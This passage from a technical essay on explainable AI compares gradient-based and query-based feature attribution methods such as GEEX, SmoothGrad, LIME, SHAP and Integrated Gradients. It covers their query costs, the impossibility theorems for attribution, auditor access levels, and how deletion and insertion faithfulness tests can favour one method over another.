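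A user with query access can approximate the same derivatives by finite differences, changing one feature at a time by a small step $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a list with a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. This takes $d + 1$ queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. For the photograph, that is 150,529.

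Recovering an arbitrary linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ takes at least $d + 1$ queries, however they are chosen, because the model has $d + 1$ unknown numbers and each query gives one equation. Fewer queries can be enough if most of the weights are zero. One gradient call returns all $d$ weights.

But the number of derivatives overstates how much a gradient shows, because all 150,528 describe tiny changes around the same input. For the film review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful", the gradient is zero for both words, while a single query with both removed shows their effect. The user has to know which words to remove, though, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra word. The argument that gradients show more for the same effort is more convincing for methods such as Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which collect gradients at many inputs.

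### How the number of samples grows with the number of features

SmoothGrad and C-LIME allow a direct comparison of cost, because they converge to the same scores but only SmoothGrad uses derivatives. Agarwal and colleagues proved how many noisy copies are enough for each method to come within an error $\eta$ of its expected scores, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$n_{\text{SmoothGrad}} \ge C\,\frac{G^2}{\eta^2}\,\ln\frac{d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{C-LIME}} \ge C'\,\frac{d\,\ln(d/\delta)}{m^2}$$

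$G$ is an upper limit on the size of the model's gradient, $C$ and $C'$ are unspecified constants, and $m$ depends on the permitted error, the noise and the size of the input. SmoothGrad's figure grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while C-LIME's grows with the number of features times its logarithm. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and everything else stays fixed, increasing the number of features from 15 to 150,528 multiplies the SmoothGrad figure by 2.6 and the C-LIME figure by about 26,000.

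Both figures are upper bounds on the number of copies the methods need, so fewer may be enough. In the experiments, about 100 sufficed. The bounds can also mispredict trends. The C-LIME bound rises as the noise shrinks towards zero, but in the experiments both methods converged faster with less noise. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their worst-case analysis causes this mismatch.

However, the experiments used datasets with only 2 to 15 features, so they do not show that 100 queries would be enough for a photograph. C-LIME's least-squares fit needs at least $d + 1$ samples for a unique solution, which is 16 for the 15-feature dataset and 150,529 for the photograph. SmoothGrad has no such minimum, since even one noisy copy gives an estimate for every pixel.

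SmoothGrad also had a small advantage on the low-dimensional data. Agarwal and colleagues compared the scores for each test input with those for ten slightly altered neighbours. SmoothGrad's scores became stable at about 200 copies. C-LIME needed more copies, and its scores still varied slightly more between neighbours.

### What grouping features loses

Most perturbation-based methods avoid making this many queries by scoring fewer features. Dividing the photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the number of queries for finite differences to 197. Words in a sentence rarely need such grouping, because removing each word of a 20-word sentence in turn takes only 21 queries. For a document of several thousand words, scoring phrases or paragraphs instead takes far fewer queries.

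Each patch of 256 pixels then gets a single score. If darkening one pixel would lower the class score by 0.3 and darkening its neighbour would raise it by 0.3, darkening the whole patch may have no effect, and both pixels will appear not to matter. Similarly, a single score for the phrase "not good" does not show that "not" reversed the effect of "good".

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) describes another disadvantage of superpixels. Superpixel algorithms place boundaries along edges in the picture, and image classifiers often rely on edges. A boundary can therefore split the pattern that the classifier uses, so LIME may miss part of it or include irrelevant pixels beside it. RISE's randomly shifted masks avoid fixed boundaries, but its maps are still blurred.

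They give an example from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Integrated Gradients highlighted pixels at the bottom centre of a picture classified as a dress, and the legs in a picture classified as trousers. This suggests that the classifier distinguishes the two by whether there is a gap between two bright areas. RISE's maps were too vague to suggest this. Filling in the gap and querying the classifier again would test the idea directly, so the two kinds of access can be complementary, with the detailed map used to choose what to alter and the query used to check it.

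Researchers can also add up pixel scores to get a score for each patch, but they cannot work out pixel scores from a patch score. The added flexibility is useful only if the pixel scores are accurate.

### Estimating Integrated Gradients from queries

In a 2023 paper, revised in 2024, Cai and Wunder tried to get pixel-level detail from model queries alone. Their method, GEEX (gradient-estimation-based explanation), estimates Integrated Gradients without computing any derivative of the model.

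The derivation starts from the average output over random inputs $z$, drawn from a distribution with density $\pi(z \mid x)$ centred on the original input $x$:

$$J(x) = \int f(z)\,\pi(z \mid x)\,dz$$

In this integral, only the density depends on $x$. Differentiating with respect to $x$ therefore requires the derivative of the density, which is known, and not the derivative of the model. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

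$$\nabla J(x) = \int f(z)\,\nabla_x \pi(z \mid x)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(z)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x)\bigr]$$

GEEX uses Gaussian noise, so $z = x + \varepsilon$, where each entry of $\varepsilon$ has standard deviation $\sigma$. The log-density is then $-\lVert z - x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. With $n$ queries, the estimate is

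$$\nabla J(x) \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x + \varepsilon_k)\,\varepsilon_k$$

Each query still returns one number, but the formula multiplies it by the entire noise image, so every query contributes to the estimate for every pixel.

To turn this into an estimate of Integrated Gradients, GEEX picks a random point on the straight line from the baseline to the input for each query, adds noise there, and multiplies the result by the feature's change in value:

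$$\text{GEEX}_i = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x' + \alpha_k(x - x') + \varepsilon_k\bigr)\,\varepsilon_{k,i}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Cai and Wunder argue that spreading the queries along the whole line gives a better estimate than making many queries at each of a few points, because samples at neighbouring points share information. They also use each noise image twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Averaging the two results cancels any constant part of the output.

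The inner estimate converges to the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Cai and Wunder state that it converges to the model's actual gradient, but the two are not equal in general. For $f(x) = x^3$, the gradient is $3x^2$, while the estimate converges to $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$. GEEX therefore converges to the Integrated Gradients of a smoothed version of the model, and its scores sum to the change in the smoothed output. With little noise, the difference is small.

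The number of pixels matters more. If the model is linear, all its weights are equal, and GEEX uses $n$ pairs of mirrored noise images, the standard error of each pixel's score is $\sqrt{(d+1)/n}$ times the score. With 5,000 queries, or 2,500 pairs, the standard error is 0.56 times the score for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels and about 10 times the score for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels.

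Real classifiers do not weight all pixels equally. GEEX reduces the error on photographs by slightly blurring the noise images, a mild form of grouping that makes neighbouring pixels change together. The blurring breaks the assumption that each pixel's noise is independent, and Cai and Wunder acknowledge a trade-off between how useful and how correct the scores are.

### How GEEX compares with true gradients

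Cai and Wunder compared methods with a deletion test, which they scored by the average proportional fall in the model's output:

$$\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(1 - \frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the image without its $i$ highest-scoring pixels, and a higher result is better. The tests used small networks for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST (handwritten digits), and the larger Inception V3 for ImageNet photographs. GEEX, RISE and LIME each had 5,000 queries. Removed pixels took either a baseline value or a random value from a Gaussian distribution. The baseline was black for the small grey images and a blurred copy of the image for the photographs.

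| Method | Access | MNIST, baseline | Fashion-MNIST, baseline | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | query | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| Estimated gradient, no path | query | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| RISE | query | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
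| LIME | query | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | none | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX slightly outscored Integrated Gradients, the method it estimates, on the small images. Cai and Wunder attribute this to GEEX's denser sampling of the path. GEEX's noise could also be responsible, since GEEX smooths the model and Integrated Gradients does not. Running Integrated Gradients with more steps, and then on noisy copies of the images, would separate the two explanations.

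On photographs, GEEX scored well below Integrated Gradients when removed pixels were set to their baseline values, though it still beat RISE and LIME. Its score moved closer to that of Integrated Gradients as the number of queries increased. This fits the argument that gradients show more for the same amount of computation. If each gradient counts as three forward passes, even 300 gradients, the most that Integrated Gradients usually uses, take only as much computation as 900 queries. Cai and Wunder point out that queries can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

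Comparing SmoothGrad with the estimated gradient shows more clearly how much derivatives help, because both methods aim at the average gradient over noisy copies of an image. On the small images, their scores were nearly identical. On photographs with random replacement values, SmoothGrad scored 0.856, while the estimated gradient scored 0.729, which is slightly worse than removing pixels in random order. If both methods used similar noise, most of this gap comes from the estimate using too few queries for so many pixels.

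SmoothGrad did worse than random order on photographs with the blurred baseline (0.378 against 0.400). Cai and Wunder attribute this to saturation, but SmoothGrad's scores do not depend on the replacement value, and the same scores did much better than random order in the other test. A likely reason is that blurring hardly changes pixels in smooth areas, so removing them has little effect. Integrated Gradients and GEEX multiply each score by the difference between the pixel and its blurred value, which moves pixels in smooth areas down the ranking. SmoothGrad uses exact derivatives for every pixel but does not adjust them for how much the test changes each one.

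The extra information in gradients helps only if a method uses it well. On ResNet50, SquareGrad performed better than SmoothGrad even though both use the same derivatives, and RISE, which uses no derivatives, performed better than both.

### Models without useful gradients

Gradient-based methods return only zeros for a random forest. GEEX avoids this problem because its derivation differentiates the noise and never the model. For example, a model might return 1 when its only feature exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of zero. GEEX with noise of 0.1 converges to almost exactly 1, the actual change in the output. Cai and Wunder say that GEEX applies to tree-based models in principle, though their experiments cover only neural networks.

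Adding Gaussian noise makes no sense for words or categories. In *GEFA*, Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) extend gradient estimation to any type of input by calculating in what they call a proxy space. They report that the method gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values, even though it follows a path like Integrated Gradients.

A known identity makes this less surprising. Suppose that each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The derivative of the average output with respect to feature $i$'s own probability is the average effect of adding that feature to a random set of other features. Averaging this derivative over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 gives each set $S$ the weight

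$$\int_0^1 p^{|S|}(1-p)^{d-|S|-1}\,dp = \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}$$

which is exactly its weight in the Shapley value. Integrated Gradients therefore gives Shapley values when the path runs through probabilities of presence instead of feature values. These probabilities vary continuously even if the input is a sentence and the model is a random forest.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries or improve the estimates. Pan, Moniz and Chawla, in *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer*, regard the many queries needed for each explanation as a barrier to practical use. They optimise an explainer with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that also estimates gradients from outcomes. Kim et al. (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, report state-of-the-art attributions from a gradient approximation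 that needs no derivatives of the model. These methods weaken the claim that detailed attributions require gradient access, but where exact gradients are available, using them is still more direct than estimating them from queries.

Gradients are also less direct for language models. A word can't be increased slightly the way a number can, so programs differentiate with respect to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The user must then combine hundreds or thousands of derivatives into one score per word. Even an exact derivative doesn't measure the effect of replacing the word with another.

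### What real interfaces return

The comparison so far has assumed that each query returns a precise score, but many commercial interfaces return less precise ones. Suppose an interface rounds probabilities to three decimal places. If the derivative for a feature is 0.02, changing that feature by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0002, which the rounding hides. The user must take larger steps and is then no longer measuring the derivative.

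A label gives even less information, because most small changes to the input don't affect it. Methods such as GEEX can still use labels if the noise is large enough to change them often, but each query to a two-class model returns at most one bit.

Occlusion also takes many queries when the interface returns only generated text. Suppose a language model answers "yes" with probability 0.5. Estimating that probability from sampled answers with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 samples. Occlusion on a 100-word prompt needs 101 such probabilities, or 252,500 samples in all. If the interface returned probabilities, 101 queries would be enough. Charnock and colleagues give the same reason for letting outside evaluators see log-probabilities, since evaluators could then estimate a model's performance directly instead of through repeated sampling.

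A perturbation-based method needs a number, so when answers are longer, the user must also decide how to score the difference between two paragraphs, and the attribution will depend on that choice. Asking the model to explain its own answer avoids the calculation, but Casper and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning. They also note that query access does not let an auditor study input and output filters separately from the model, so if a chatbot refuses a request, an attribution may describe what triggered a filter.

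Developers have reasons to limit access to their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders can use log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and access to gradients and activations could help them recover parameters. An interface that computes gradients on the developer's servers reduces this risk, but the person who wants the explanation rarely decides whether to offer one.

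### Access for auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They say query-based explanations are often misleading and count gradient-based attribution among the benefits of white-box access, but most of their case rests on stronger attacks, fine-tuning and the study of activations, and it does not establish that gradient-based attributions are more faithful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and asks when auditors need more. Charnock and colleagues proposed an answer in 2026: black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access, including gradients, for step-changes in capability or when the decision to deploy depends on the results. They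 link these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had only one week, which leaves little time to work out why two attribution methods disagree, even with gradient access.

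## The view that neither is reliable until the question is fixed

Even with full access to a lending model, an auditor has to decide what to ask about it. One auditor may want to know whether a higher income would improve an applicant's score, and another whether the model relies on the applicant's postcode. Both might run SHAP, the family of methods that estimate Shapley values, and look for their answers in the same list of numbers. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for some questions of this kind, answers based on either SHAP or Integrated Gradients can be no better than random guesses. They recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model for the answer.

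### Two loan models with the same scores

Take two invented models of a loan score, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings:

$$f_A(x) = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(3x_1,\; 2 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The applicant is at $(1,1)$ and the baseline is $(0,0)$. In model A, more income always raises the score. In model B, the score peaks at an income of 0.5 and then falls, so raising this applicant's income by 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2.

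Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both return $(1, 0.5)$ for both models. In model B, the derivative with respect to income is 3 for the first half of the Integrated Gradients path and −1 for the second, which averages 1, the same as in model A. The Shapley values also match because the features don't interact, so income adds 1 and savings add 0.5 in either order. A user who takes the income score to mean that a higher income would help is right about model A but wrong about model B, and comparing the two methods wouldn't reveal the mistake.

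### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. In the loan example, hypothesis $H_0$ is that the extra income raises the score, and $H_1$ is that it lowers it. The user sees only the scores $\Phi(f,x)$ and follows some rule $h$, which gives the probability of concluding $H_1$. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0}\bigl[1 - h(\Phi(f,x))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\Phi(f,x))$$

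Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly concluding $H_0$ across the models that fit $H_0$, and sensitivity is the equivalent for $H_1$. A user who ignores the scores and concludes $H_1$ with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which sum to 1. The attribution helps only if some rule for drawing conclusions from the scores achieves a sum above 1.

The theorem has a premise about the models and two about the method. The class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther off. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The method must be complete, so that its scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. It must also be linear. The proof uses linearity for models that add up separate functions of single features, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$,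 where each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. Together, completeness and linearity leave only one possible score for each feature of such a model:

$$\Phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_j(X'_j)\bigr]$$

Here $X'_j$ is the baseline value, which may be random. The score depends only on the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline.

A model can therefore combine any behaviour near the input with any score, because the function can be changed farther away until its baseline average produces that score. This means that a model that satisfies $H_0$ and another that satisfies $H_1$ can have identical scores. If the rule selects $H_1$ with probability $h$ for those scores, it is correct with probability $1-h$ on the first model and $h$ on the second, so specificity and sensitivity sum to at most 1.

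The recipe works only if at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. If only 1 per cent of it does, the function has to change there by 100 times the desired shift in the average, which makes the misleading model more extreme.

The theorem concerns one method at a time, and it would still hold if SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same scores for every model, as they do for the two loan models. Some surveys wrongly describe it as a proof that attribution methods must disagree. The methods are also still useful for some questions. For example, a user can add up the scores to get the exact difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

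The loan example relies on incomes other than 0 and 1, whereas a word in a review is either present or absent. Interactions between words create the same ambiguity. The capped film-review function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$, the additive function $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$ and the product function $x_1 x_2 + 0.3\,x_3$ all have the scores $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$ under both SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Removing "awful" from the full review lowers the output by 0 in the capped function, 0.5 in the additive function and 1 in the product function.

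### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, none of which is complete in general. It does not cover occlusion either, since the occlusion scores for the left and right shoes added up to twice the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also exclude conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the remaining ones. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model does not use if that feature is correlated with one that the model uses.

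A method that falls outside the theorem can still be unreliable. The plain gradient distinguishes the loan models, since the derivative for income is 1 in model A and −1 in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient succeeds when the question is local enough. But for an applicant with an income of 0.4 in model B, the gradient is 3, even though raising that income by 0.8 would lower the score.

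LIME cannot distinguish the original pair of models if it removes features by setting them to zero, because it then evaluates only four inputs, and both models return 0, 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for them. Every method that only switches features between their actual and baseline values will give the two models the same scores, whether or not it satisfies completeness. C-LIME would distinguish them if its noise were small, because it samples incomes close to 1. But no single setting suits every question, because Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows that a linear explanation must fit badly in some neighbourhood.

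*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method for large models. Its developers chose not to require the scores to sum to the prediction, partly to avoid the impossibility theorem. The proof therefore does not apply, but the method still needs separate evidence that its scores are right.

### Tests on trained networks

A theorem about possible models does not show how attribution methods perform on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on neural networks trained on real data. They turned each score into an answer by checking whether it passed a threshold, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. They plotted sensitivity against one minus specificity, where random guessing falls on the diagonal and a useful method lies above it.

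In their poster, Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the impossibility result applies to these networks too. The experiments matter because nobody designed these networks to mislead. However, the paper presents the results only as curves, without reporting the area under them, so it is hard to tell how much worse one method is than another.

### Querying the model for the answer

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that understanding a black-box model is not a well-defined aim without a concrete task. Their examples include determining how income affects the predicted probability of a loan default and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Once users specify which features to change, by how much, and what result would count as a yes, they can make those changes and query the model.

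For the loan applicant, this takes one extra query. At an income of 1.2, model A returns 1.7 and model B returns 1.3, compared with 1.5 at the current income. A broader question needs more queries. Suppose the user wants to know for what share of applicants a rise of 0.2 would help. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the share in a random sample of $n$ applicants is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

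$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05, that means 738 applicants and two queries for each. The figure doesn't depend on the number of features or the shape of the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that brute-force querying can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients, though testing every feature takes more queries. With ten features, testing an increase in each one for the same 738 applicants takes 11 queries per applicant, or 8,118 in total. Fitting KernelSHAP exactly with a single baseline would take 1,024 queries for one applicant, and those queries might not include the change the user wants to know about.

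This argument favours query access, because the direct approach needs no derivatives. It doesn't favour LIME or KernelSHAP, which use their queries for other comparisons. The applicant couldn't learn what happens at an income of 1.2 from any number of masks. Gradients are still better for questions about very small changes to many features.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also start from the task. They treat an explanation as a signal and value it by how much it is expected to improve a specified decision. Suppose that models A and B are equally likely, and the applicant must decide whether to work extra hours that would raise their income by 0.2. With only the SHAP scores, the expected change in the loan score is zero whatever the applicant decides, so the scores have no value for this decision. One query lets the applicant work the extra hours only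 if the bank uses model A, for an expected gain of 0.1.

### What an explanation rules out

A user who can't name a task in advance might still hope to learn something about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation provides such information. It starts with the set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The user keeps only the functions that match the model's prediction at an input $x_0$, and then only those that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the remaining set strictly less complex.

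They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}}\bigl(s_1\,g(x^{(1)}) + \dots + s_n\,g(x^{(n)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The $n$ inputs $x^{(i)}$ are random, and each label $s_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each draw, the formula takes the function that best matches the labels. If learning the explanation doesn't reduce how well the best function matches them, the model could still do almost anything on other inputs.

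This standard differs from faithfulness. An explanation that just repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no functions. Other explanations rule out a few functions without giving the user useful information. For example, a decision tree's gradient is almost always zero, which excludes only the trees that have a split exactly at the input.

#### Gradients

A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial. For example, $x$ and $x - 20x^2$ both equal 0 and have a gradient of 1 at $x = 0$, but at $x = 0.1$ the first is 0.1 and the second is −0.1. Replacing 20 with a large enough number moves this sign reversal as close to zero as one likes. Günther and colleagues extend this idea to any random set of inputs and labels. A polynomial of high enough degree can fit the labels, have the required output and gradient at $x_0$, and keep its outputs between −1 and 1.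 The same holds for the set of all differentiable functions.

It also holds if the user knows that the model is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. The two-pixel function with the rapid ripple is an example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Its gradient mostly reflects the ripple, but a few widely spaced queries would reveal the linear part almost exactly.

Gradients become informative if they are bounded and smooth, which means that their length never exceeds some $\alpha$ and that they change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The smoothness limits how fast the model can depart from the gradient's prediction:

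$$\bigl|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\bigr| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x - x_0 \rVert^2$$

If the gradient at $x_0$ has length $g$ and its rate of change is at most $\beta$, any step in its direction shorter than $2g/\beta$ must raise the output. For $x - 20x^2$ at $x_0 = 0$, $\beta$ is 40, so the guarantee holds until $x = 0.05$, where the function returns to zero. Bounding only the gradient's length isn't enough, because the gradient could reverse over an arbitrarily short distance.

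Günther and colleagues suggest a way to get this benefit without assuming that the whole model is smooth. Whoever provides the explanation can add a guarantee that the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ per unit of distance within a radius $r$ of the input. They prove that gradients with this guarantee are informative even when the user knows only that the model's gradients are bounded. The guarantee must come from someone who can inspect the model, since a user with finitely many queries can't rule out a sharp change in the gradient between the queried points.

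#### Other explanations

The SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any random sample without changing its outputs at those points, so the scores don't constrain its behaviour on the sample, though SHAP uses points much farther from $x_0$ than a gradient does. This holds even for sums of deep trees that each use one feature, although SHAP recovers every tree's contribution at $x_0$ exactly.

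The paper also covers anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 30,000 and no missed payments", that marks out a region where the model mostly gives the same label. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function or any polynomial | linear, or has bounded and smooth gradients |
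| SHAP | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

The anchor without exceptions and the nearest counterfactual remain informative for very flexible models because each describes a whole region. If the nearest input with a different label is at distance $r$, every input closer than $r$ has the same label as the original. Günther and colleagues point out that practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest.

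An explanation can be "uninformative" under this definition and still answer the user's question, because the definition measures what the explanation implies about inputs in general. Suppose a loan applicant learns that the bank would have approved them with 5,000 more in income. For a flexible model, this counterfactual counts as uninformative because it fixes the label at only one point, but it may be exactly what the applicant wanted to know. The same is true of a single query result, so the definition doesn't undermine direct querying, which is meant only to answer the question that the user asked.

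### Worst cases and trained networks

Both sets of proofs rely on models that someone could build but that training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that trained networks may have structure that the theorem ignores, which is why they ran experiments. Even a little knowledge of that structure can change the result. If the bank guarantees that its score never falls as income rises, model B is impossible, and income can no longer get a positive attribution when more of it would hurt the applicant. It can still get one when more income would have no effect. For example, the function $\min(2x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$ never falls as income rises and gives income the same attribution of 1, but more income would not raise this applicant's score.

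For networks, the relevant structure might be smoothness. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and still have low curvature, which puts them closer to the case where gradients are informative. But their definition is binary and doesn't specify how small $\beta$ must be before a gradient is useful in practice.

They nevertheless conclude that current explanations of single predictions are unsuitable for auditing and other high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. This conclusion goes further than the proofs support, because the proofs assume the user knows nothing about how training shapes a model. But a user who relies on such knowledge should be able to state it and give evidence for it, and attribution reports rarely do either.

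### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Researchers could also use attributions to suggest what to test, rather than as the test itself. A misleading score then wastes a few queries, and a method is useful if it suggests better candidates than a person would pick unaided. The impossibility theorem is less damaging to this use, because a method can suggest good candidates even if it is wrong about the least favourable model. The Integrated Gradients maps of dresses and trousers are an example of this use.

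How well this works depends on what the hypothesis is about. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random starting point. All the networks performed well, but their maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The average was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter. The study questions whether such maps are a sound way to discover medically relevant features. The low correlation is weaker evidence against hypotheses about one particular network, because equally accurate networks can rely on different parts of a trace, and faithful maps would then differ too. The study also notes that the maps are vague. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat, could mean that its height, shape or timing matters.

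Even a faithful score can suggest a false hypothesis about the data. Suppose one sensor records a heartbeat plus electrical hum, another records only the hum, and a model subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor is a suppressor variable, which has no statistical association with the outcome but helps the model cancel noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the plain gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give such variables non-zero scores. Such a score is useful to an engineer who asks which inputs the model uses, but it could lead a cardiologist looking for signs of disease to investigate electrical noise. Changing the hum and querying the model again would confirm that the model uses it, but only data on patients could show that the hum is unrelated to their hearts.

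## Whether tests of faithfulness favour one family

To find out which family suggests better hypotheses, researchers mostly use automatic tests that alter the input according to the attributions and record how the model responds. RISE's lead on ResNet50 came from such a test, which blanks out pixels and queries the model. RISE produces its scores in the same way, so the test's design may have favoured it.

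### How the tests work

The deletion and insertion tests average the model's outputs as features leave or enter the input in order of attribution. If $x^{-k}$ is the input without its $k$ highest-scoring features and $x^{+k}$ is the baseline with only those $k$ features added, the scores are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x^{+k})$$

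A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so doubling the largest attribution doesn't change either score. They also assume that the baseline represents a feature's absence and that the model responds to partly blanked inputs much as it does to ordinary ones.

μFidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions. It draws random sets $S$ of features, sets each one to the baseline, and correlates the fall in output with the total attribution of the removed features:

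$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\,\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f\bigl(x_{[x_S = x'_S]}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

This assumes that a good list of scores predicts joint effects by simple addition, which fails when features interact.

### How the stopping point picks the winner

The film-review function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$ returns 1.3 for the full review. Occlusion and the plain gradient rank "slow" ($x_3$) first, while the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients rank "awful" and "dreadful" ($x_1$ and $x_2$) above it. The table also includes an order with "slow" between "awful" and "dreadful".

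| Order | Output after one removal | After two | After three | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ (occlusion, gradient) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (Shapley, Integrated Gradients) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.20 |

Which order does better depends on where the deletion test stops, and nothing in the model determines where it should stop. Over the full deletion curve, the Shapley order does better, scoring 0.53 against 0.67 for the occlusion order (lower is better). If the test stops after one removal, the occlusion order does better, because removing "slow" lowers the output to 1.0 and removing "awful" leaves it at 1.3. After two removals, the Shapley order is ahead again, with an average of 0.8 against 1.0.

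Deletion and insertion can also contradict each other. The order $x_1, x_3, x_2$ has the best insertion score, because "awful" and "slow" are enough to restore the full output, but the worst deletion score, because "dreadful" keeps the output high until the last step. This order suits someone who wants a short list of words that is enough for the prediction, while the Shapley order suits someone who wants the words whose removal would undo it.

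μFidelity depends even more sharply on a setting. When the test removes one feature at a time, the output falls by 0, 0 and 0.3. These are exactly the occlusion scores, so occlusion gets a correlation of 1, while the Shapley scores $(0.5, 0.5, 0.3)$ get −1. When the test removes pairs, the output falls by 1.0 without the two strong words and by 0.3 for each of the other pairs. The Shapley scores for these pairs add up to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives a correlation of 1. The occlusion scores add up to 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which gives −1. Changing the size of the sets from one to two therefore takes one method from the best possible result to the worst, and the other from the worst to the best.

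### Removing features and retraining

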